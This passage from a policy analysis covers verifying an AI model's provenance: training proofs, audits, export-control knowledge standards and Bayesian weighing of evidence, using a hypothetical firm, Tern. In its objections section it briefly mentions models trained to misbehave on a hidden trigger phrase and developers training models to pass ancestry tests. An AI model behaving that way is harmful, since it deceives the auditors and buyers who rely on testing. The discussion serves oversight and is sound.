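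Proving a whole training run still takes too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, the 18,000 steps in the 2023 experiment by Choi and colleagues would take about six months to prove, and a language model would need longer per step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only light fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small set of additional weights. Each step took about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about two days. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second.

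In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test material, and the proof shows how well the model did on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof covers a rounded copy of the weights and doesn't show how the developer obtained them. A similar proof could in principle show how often a secret model agrees with a suspected parent, so the ministry could test Tern's ancestry without seeing its weights.

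Auditors could query hidden training data in the same way. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that committed weights were trained on a committed dataset and later answers an auditor's questions about either. An official might ask how many documents came from a particular website. The answer would be correct for the committed file, but the proof can't show who wrote the file or whether Tern had mislabelled its contents.

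### Who would do the checking

Technical records help only if outsiders can examine them, and each way of examining them depends in a different way on the country where they are kept.

| Form of checking | Who does it | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | A private firm, under contract to the company | Permission for the auditors to work there and take their findings abroad |
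| End-use check | Officials of the country that exported the chips | Permission to visit, and often an escort |
| Evidence request | The state's own police, prosecutors or courts | Willingness to collect the evidence and send it |
| Treaty inspection | An international body or the other side's inspectors | A signed agreement and continuing access |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Insiders, or another state's agencies | Nothing |

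In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be and serve the declared purpose. China's commerce ministry arranges American checks there, and for years it delayed many of them. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder, and after another 60 days can begin moving it to the Entity List. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List because checks had gone ahead. These checks are designed to find equipment, so an inspector could confirm that Tern's provider still had its chips without learning anything about Tern's model, unless the licence also entitled the inspector to see training records.

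Evidence requests are slower and depend more on goodwill. The United States and China have had a mutual legal assistance agreement for criminal cases since 2001, but either can refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security. Officials of the requested state also choose what to collect, and they may want to protect the company. Redomiciling can help investigators. Tern's move left board minutes in Singapore and access logs in Malaysia, so an American prosecutor could ask those governments for evidence without going through Beijing.

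A dispute over auditors shows how a reluctant state can come to accept foreign inspections. American law requires a public board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but China refused full access to its firms for more than a decade. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would end American trading in a company's shares if the board had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years, a period later shortened to two. To protect its companies' access to American capital, China signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the board said it had obtained complete access for the first time.

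### Proposals for international agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for checking compliance with AI rules between states. It separates confirming that declared training was as described from finding undeclared training. Tern could keep perfect records of one training run and hide another, and no hash or rerun of the declared run would reveal the hidden one.

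Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical, using security features inside the chips, added devices that intercept traffic between chips, or added sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that the staff-based methods could start soonest, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The technical methods will probably be possible to evade until researchers solve a long list of problems.

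Some of that research has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that an H200 chip draws to check its operator's claims about what the chip is doing. A more drastic idea is to let a large training run start only after every party to an agreement has approved it cryptographically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has built a prototype and that it is unclear what should happen if one party doesn't respond.

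Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This is probably right, but it replaces an engineering problem with a political one, since the state has to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal as a sign of violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, but this only works on states that have signed. Their proposal covers uses of thousands of chips for several months, so a run like Tern's, on 256 chips, would be too small to be covered.

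### Secrets, data laws and old models

Reruns expose the developer's most valuable property, because the verifier needs the weights, data and code. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the reruns on a sealed, offline cluster that both sides trust, so that only hashes and a verdict leave it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead proposes doing them inside protected hardware, where many machines can check different parts of the record at once. This is easier to arrange but again requires trusting the chipmaker.

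The law may forbid disclosure even if the company agrees. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The Hangzhou engineers could break it by sending a training log to American investigators. If Beijing adopts its proposed AI export controls, sending a checkpoint to Paris for a rerun might need a licence too. In Europe, training text that contains personal data is subject to privacy law.

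The verifier may therefore have to go to the records. If that is impossible, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun a chosen segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then selects one of the shorter segments, and they repeat the process until the remaining piece is small enough to check elsewhere. This would also help a verifier who lacks the right chips, though an official would still have to obtain the last piece.

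Past training is harder to verify. A hash that Tern makes today can fix the contents of an old file but can't prove when Tern created the file. Developers routinely save some checkpoints in case a machine fails, so a verifier may be able to rerun parts of an old run if the developer also kept the data and its order. This would be weaker evidence than a rerun from checkpoints whose hashes an outsider had held since the original run. If the developer has deleted the files, only ancestry tests, invoices and data centre logs remain.

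Governments could avoid the same problem with future models by making records a condition of something developers want. For example, BIS could license chips for Tern's Malaysian provider on condition that customers with large training runs deposit weekly hashes and accept random reruns. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips might let American companies sell more of them than a ban does. The French ministry could set a similar condition in its contract. Either condition would have to start from a fixed date, with the origin of older models marked as unproven, because demanding records that never existed would encourage companies to invent them. Both conditions would become less effective as Chinese developers came to depend less on American chips and foreign customers.

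## Weighing the evidence and acting on it

The French ministry will rarely get records good enough to settle where a model came from, but it still has to decide whether to buy. Suppose Tern Pte offers it a language model and says a new team trained the model from scratch in Singapore. An investigator checks the claim in six steps.

| Step | What the investigator learns | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
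| Registry | Tern Pte is a Singapore company with one shareholder, Tern Holdings in the Cayman Islands | Anyone could own Tern Holdings |
| Owners | Founders 35 percent, staff 10, American funds 55; the founders appoint four of seven directors | A private agreement, or Chinese investors inside the funds |
| Staff history | Nine of the 14 people credited with the model were on the Hangzhou payroll during the training run | The other five may have led the work |
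| Compute claim | 256 chips running for 60 days could have done at most 80 percent of the calculation | Tern may have used more chips, or less text, than it says |
| Ancestry test | The model agrees with a Hangzhou laboratory's open-weight model significantly more than with any control | Both may have learned from the same text |
| Data records | The dataset list names no other model, and no early checkpoints survive | Tern may have deleted the checkpoints to save space |

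The payroll shows that most of the team was neither new nor in Singapore, which disproves part of Tern's statement. The investigator can report this as fact, but can only estimate the probability that the model began as another company's weights.

### Why a test result depends on prior suspicion

Suppose the ancestry test detects 85 percent of derived models and falsely flags 5 percent of independent ones. If one suspect in five has a derived model, then among 100 suspects the test flags 17 of the 20 derived models and 4 of the 80 independent ones, so 17 of the 21 positive results, or 81 percent, are correct. If only one suspect in fifty has a derived model, then among 1,000 suspects the same test flags 17 of the 20 derived models and 49 of the 980 independent ones, so only 17 of the 66 positive results, or 26 percent, are correct.

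The arithmetic is simpler with odds. A one in five chance is odds of 1 to 4. A positive result multiplies the odds by 85 ÷ 5 = 17, giving 17 to 4, and a negative result multiplies them by 15 ÷ 95, or about 0.16. A suspect who starts at one in five and tests negative still has about a 4 percent chance of having a derived model.

The investigator can combine the evidence about Tern in the same way. If one in fifty developers who claim to have trained from scratch did not, the odds that Tern's claim is false start at 1 to 49. If a compute shortfall like Tern's is twelve times as common among false claims as among true ones, the odds become 12 to 49, a probability of about one in five. The positive ancestry test raises the probability to 81 percent. Tern's missing checkpoints add less, because honest developers also delete checkpoints. If missing checkpoints are twice as common among false claims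 as among true ones, the probability rises to 89 percent.

Tern could have changed the result by producing an early checkpoint whose output was still nonsense, if the ministry had received that checkpoint's hash during training. If only one false claimant in a hundred could do that, and nearly every honest one could, the probability that Tern's claim was false would have fallen from 81 percent to about 4 percent.

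These multipliers are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each piece of evidence would be wrong for a different reason. A careless company might both misreport its chips and lose its checkpoints, so those two pieces of evidence together should count for less than the product of their multipliers. Repeating the agreement test with new prompts would add almost nothing if the two models had learned from the same Chinese web pages. A positive result from the training-order test would add much more, because shared text doesn't cause false positives on that test.

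It is also hard to know a test's real false-alarm rate. Nikolić and colleagues use a significance level of 5 percent, which limits only the errors due to chance. They can't calculate a limit for errors caused by similar training data or badly chosen controls, so they measure these on models whose history they know. In their more varied collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from other models. If most of the developers being tested were telling the truth, a smaller share of positive results would be correct.

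This is a strong argument against testing every model on the market and treating each match as a finding. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for security screening of US government employees. In its example, someone who failed the test had an 81 percent chance of being deceptive if half of those tested were, but only a 0.4 percent chance if one in 1,000 was. The council also found that officials tended to regard anyone who passed as cleared, although spies are so rare that a pass added little to what they already knew.

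Blanket tests can still help officials decide where to look next. An official who screens 1,000 models and gets 66 matches could ask those 66 developers for training logs. About 49 of them would be honest. The request would take some of their time, but it wouldn't harm their reputations if the official kept the list private.

### How sure a decision-maker has to be

Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and in American export cases they must also show that the defendant acted wilfully. An agency seeking a civil penalty generally has to show that a violation is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities). With a probability of 89 percent, the ministry could win a civil dispute over whether Tern had misdescribed its model, if the court accepted the investigator's estimates. A criminal court would probably acquit, because a doubt of about one in nine is reasonable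 and prosecutors would also have to prove which people at Tern knew.

What the exporter knew also matters under American export rules. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, explain that "knowledge" in these rules includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability". The definition dates from 1996 and resembles one in an older American law against bribing foreign officials. Under the current text, BIS can infer such awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

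Carlson and Huneke expect export officials to build cases from circumstantial evidence, as bribery prosecutors have done for decades. In one bribery case, the defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in the country, had seen press allegations against a business partner, and used shell companies as intermediaries with that partner. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they were enough to make the case.

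The rules give no percentage for "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, so the agency evidently thought the two phrases meant different things. The rules still use "high probability".

BIS's *Know your customer guidance* gives exporters a procedure for applying the standard day to day. An exporter who sees no warning signs may rely on what the customer says. One who sees a warning sign has a duty to inquire, and shipping without resolving it risks a finding that the exporter had "knowledge" of a violation. If doubts remain, the exporter should refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. Telling sales staff not to ask questions is no defence, and one employee's knowledge can count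 as the firm's. For example, a chip seller whose engineer had heard that Tern's founders ran the company from Hangzhou could no longer rely on Tern's Singapore address.

According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025), a Senate report criticised BIS for never having imposed significant penalties on companies that knew there was a high probability of a violation. Huneke thought the wording of a penalty against the chipmaker Alpha and Omega was a sign that this would change.

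American investors face a stricter definition of knowledge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 850.216* (2024), part of Treasury's investment rules, counts "reason to know" as well as actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. Treasury could argue that a fund had reason to know where Tern's engineers worked, even if nobody at the fund had asked.

Adding a company to the Entity List requires the least certainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. In its 2025 chip guidance, BIS warned that it could list foreign companies that had broken no rule. This explains how it could list Megaspeed without finding that any chips had been diverted.

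Under *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. If four departments vote, three can list a company and any one of the four can keep it there. A low standard of proof is easier to defend for a preventive measure than for a punishment, but the unanimity rule makes mistakes hard to correct.

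### Matching the action to the certainty

The right action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *C* be the harm an action does to an honest company, *H* the harm it prevents if the suspicion is correct, and *p* the probability that the suspicion is correct. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). The table applies the formula to invented sums for Tern.

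| Action | Harm if Tern is honest | Harm prevented if it is not | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | $20,000 | $1 million | 2 percent |
| Attach conditions | $100,000 | $1 million | 9 percent |
| Refuse the contract | $2 million | $3 million | 40 percent |
| Undo a completed purchase of Tern | $30 million | $10 million | 75 percent |

Calculations like these leave out harms that are hard to price, such as a threat to national security or a founder's loss of the freedom to travel. The ranking of the actions is more reliable than the percentages.

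Requiring disclosure makes sense as soon as there is a specific reason for doubt. Upstage settled a critic's accusation within three days by opening its training records. The critic later told The Asia Business Daily and other media that it had seemed right to raise the issue publicly before cross-checking the evidence. A private request for the same records would have answered the question without a public accusation.

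Conditions are appropriate when doubts remain but someone can monitor the risk. A chip licence could require weekly hashes and random reruns. The ministry could buy the model on condition that Tern names the parent model and runs everything on French servers. At 89 percent, the ministry would also be justified in refusing the contract, but it may not need to. If the suspected parent's licence allows reuse, Tern's offence is the false statement, and correcting it might be enough.

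A private supplier can usually refuse a customer on much weaker evidence than a public authority would need, because it has no obligation to sell. A ministry that rejects a bidder may have to defend its reasons in court, so it should record what evidence it relied on and which parts were estimates.

Undoing a completed deal needs the most certainty because it harms the most people and only partly works. The order against Manus returned the shares, but it couldn't remove what Meta's staff had learned. Governments can avoid much of this harm by reviewing a deal before it closes, when a mistaken suspicion delays the deal by a few months. Ownership and the location of staff are easier to document than a model's ancestry, so they are a safer basis for an order to undo a deal.

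### Objections to control by origin

For faults that a test can find, a buyer does better to test the model than to rely on its origin, because a model from a friendly country can be insecure and a Chinese one can be harmless. But a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase would probably miss it. Origin also indicates which government could put pressure on the developer over future updates. These are reasons to examine some suppliers more closely, but hardly reasons to ban every foreign part. The US General Services Administration came to a similar position when it dropped its proposed ban on foreign components.

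Another objection is that a rule with no end date punishes emigrant founders for where they began. Siew (2026), in *Blocked Manus deal*, asks whether Beijing will always be able to reach a company that benefited even slightly from China's technology industry. Siew compares this to Malaysia scrutinising Grab, the ride-hailing company, which started there and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2014.

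Such rules can also encourage discrimination. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in February 2022 after critics accused it of bias against people of Chinese descent. The official who ended it accepted that it had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Selective testing can make such bias look justified. If investigators test only models by Chinese-born founders, any derived models they find will come from those founders, and they may then cite the results as a reason to keep testing those founders' models.

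The best reply to concerns about bias is that a rule can examine what a company does now. Under the American headquarters test, a company no longer counts as headquartered in China if its founders actually run it from another country, wherever they were born. Treasury's investment rules are harder to defend this way, because they count the shares and board votes of Chinese citizens, and changing citizenship takes years. Investigators can reduce the risk of bias by using facts about a model, such as a compute shortfall, to choose which companies to test.

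When a ministry downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer can neither see the ministry's data nor switch the model off, but the model's flaws come with the weights. Nikolić and colleagues point out that when an audit finds a problem in a base model, organisations need to know which of their other models descend from it, so that they can withdraw, retrain or strengthen them. A record of each model's ancestry helps with this more than a test of the developer's nationality. For example, a company that had removed Kimi K3 from its approved list for security reasons would want to know that Harvey's Tenet was built on it.

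Stricter rules may also push companies towards better concealment. Writing about the Entity List, CSIS argued that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries. In *China’s ‘Singapore Washing’ at Heart of Nvidia Scandal*, Tatlow and Feng describe Chinese companies registering in Singapore to obscure where their leaders and money come from. Technical tests have the same problem, because a developer who knows how a test works can try to train a model to pass it.

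Concealment is risky, however, because hiding a Chinese parent usually requires a false statement to a supplier or a bank, which can itself be a crime. Rules can also target things that are harder to change than a company name. BIS can list an address with a high risk of diversion, so that exporters need a licence to deal with any company that uses it. This catches new companies registered at the same office, but it also catches honest tenants, and smugglers can rent another office. The objection is strongest against rules that depend on a single fact, such as a 50 percent stake, because companies know exactly what to change.

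### Founders, investors and Singapore

The rules have clearly affected some founders. Siew thought that barring the two Manus founders from leaving China should alarm others who wanted to move a company after building it there. Some entrepreneurs were less troubled by the outbound investment rules that followed. They told Lim and Loo (*China's new Jul 1 investment rules reshape firms' overseas expansion*, 2026) that these merely formalised the geopolitical realities they already faced. Other founders may have less reason to leave. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary by a *Financial Times* writer, reports that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. That change is hard to separate from the effect of the restrictions.

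For investors, the main effect so far is extra work before a deal. Yinglan Tan, founder of the Singapore venture firm Insignia Ventures Partners, told Semafor that the Manus case had introduced "a new layer of diligence risk". Tan said investors now had to ask how Beijing and Washington might view a deal, a harder question than whether a company was registered in Singapore.

Siew also predicted that Singapore would lose talent and investment. The available figures don't show this yet. According to Leow (2026, *Is Singapore still South-east Asia’s headquarters haven?*), headquarters and professional services made up 62.5 percent of businesses' spending commitments in Singapore in 2025, up from 27.2 percent in 2021. Those commitments predate the Manus order and cover every industry. Leow also mentions that the clothing retailer H&M moved its regional headquarters to Kuala Lumpur in 2026, though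 observers doubted many others would follow.

Evidence from after the order is mostly about American companies. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed S$300 million ($234 million) to Singapore's AI industry in May, the month after the order. Chinese technology groups were offering people with AI doctorates $150,000 to $273,000 a year to work there. At the start of December, *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (The Business Times, 2026) still described Singapore as a place where American and Chinese firms could compete for regional business. Some leading American AI tools are unavailable in Hong Kong. These reports don't count the founders who decided not to leave China, and the Megaspeed case has since further strained Singapore's reputation for neutrality.

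Chinese restrictions may have created some jobs in Singapore. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the Israeli data company Bright Data, told Ang that some Chinese customers' researchers couldn't leave the country without telling the government. Those customers therefore had to open Singapore offices and hire local people. An investigator who examined such a company would find staff in Singapore who had never worked in China. Tern claimed to have such staff.
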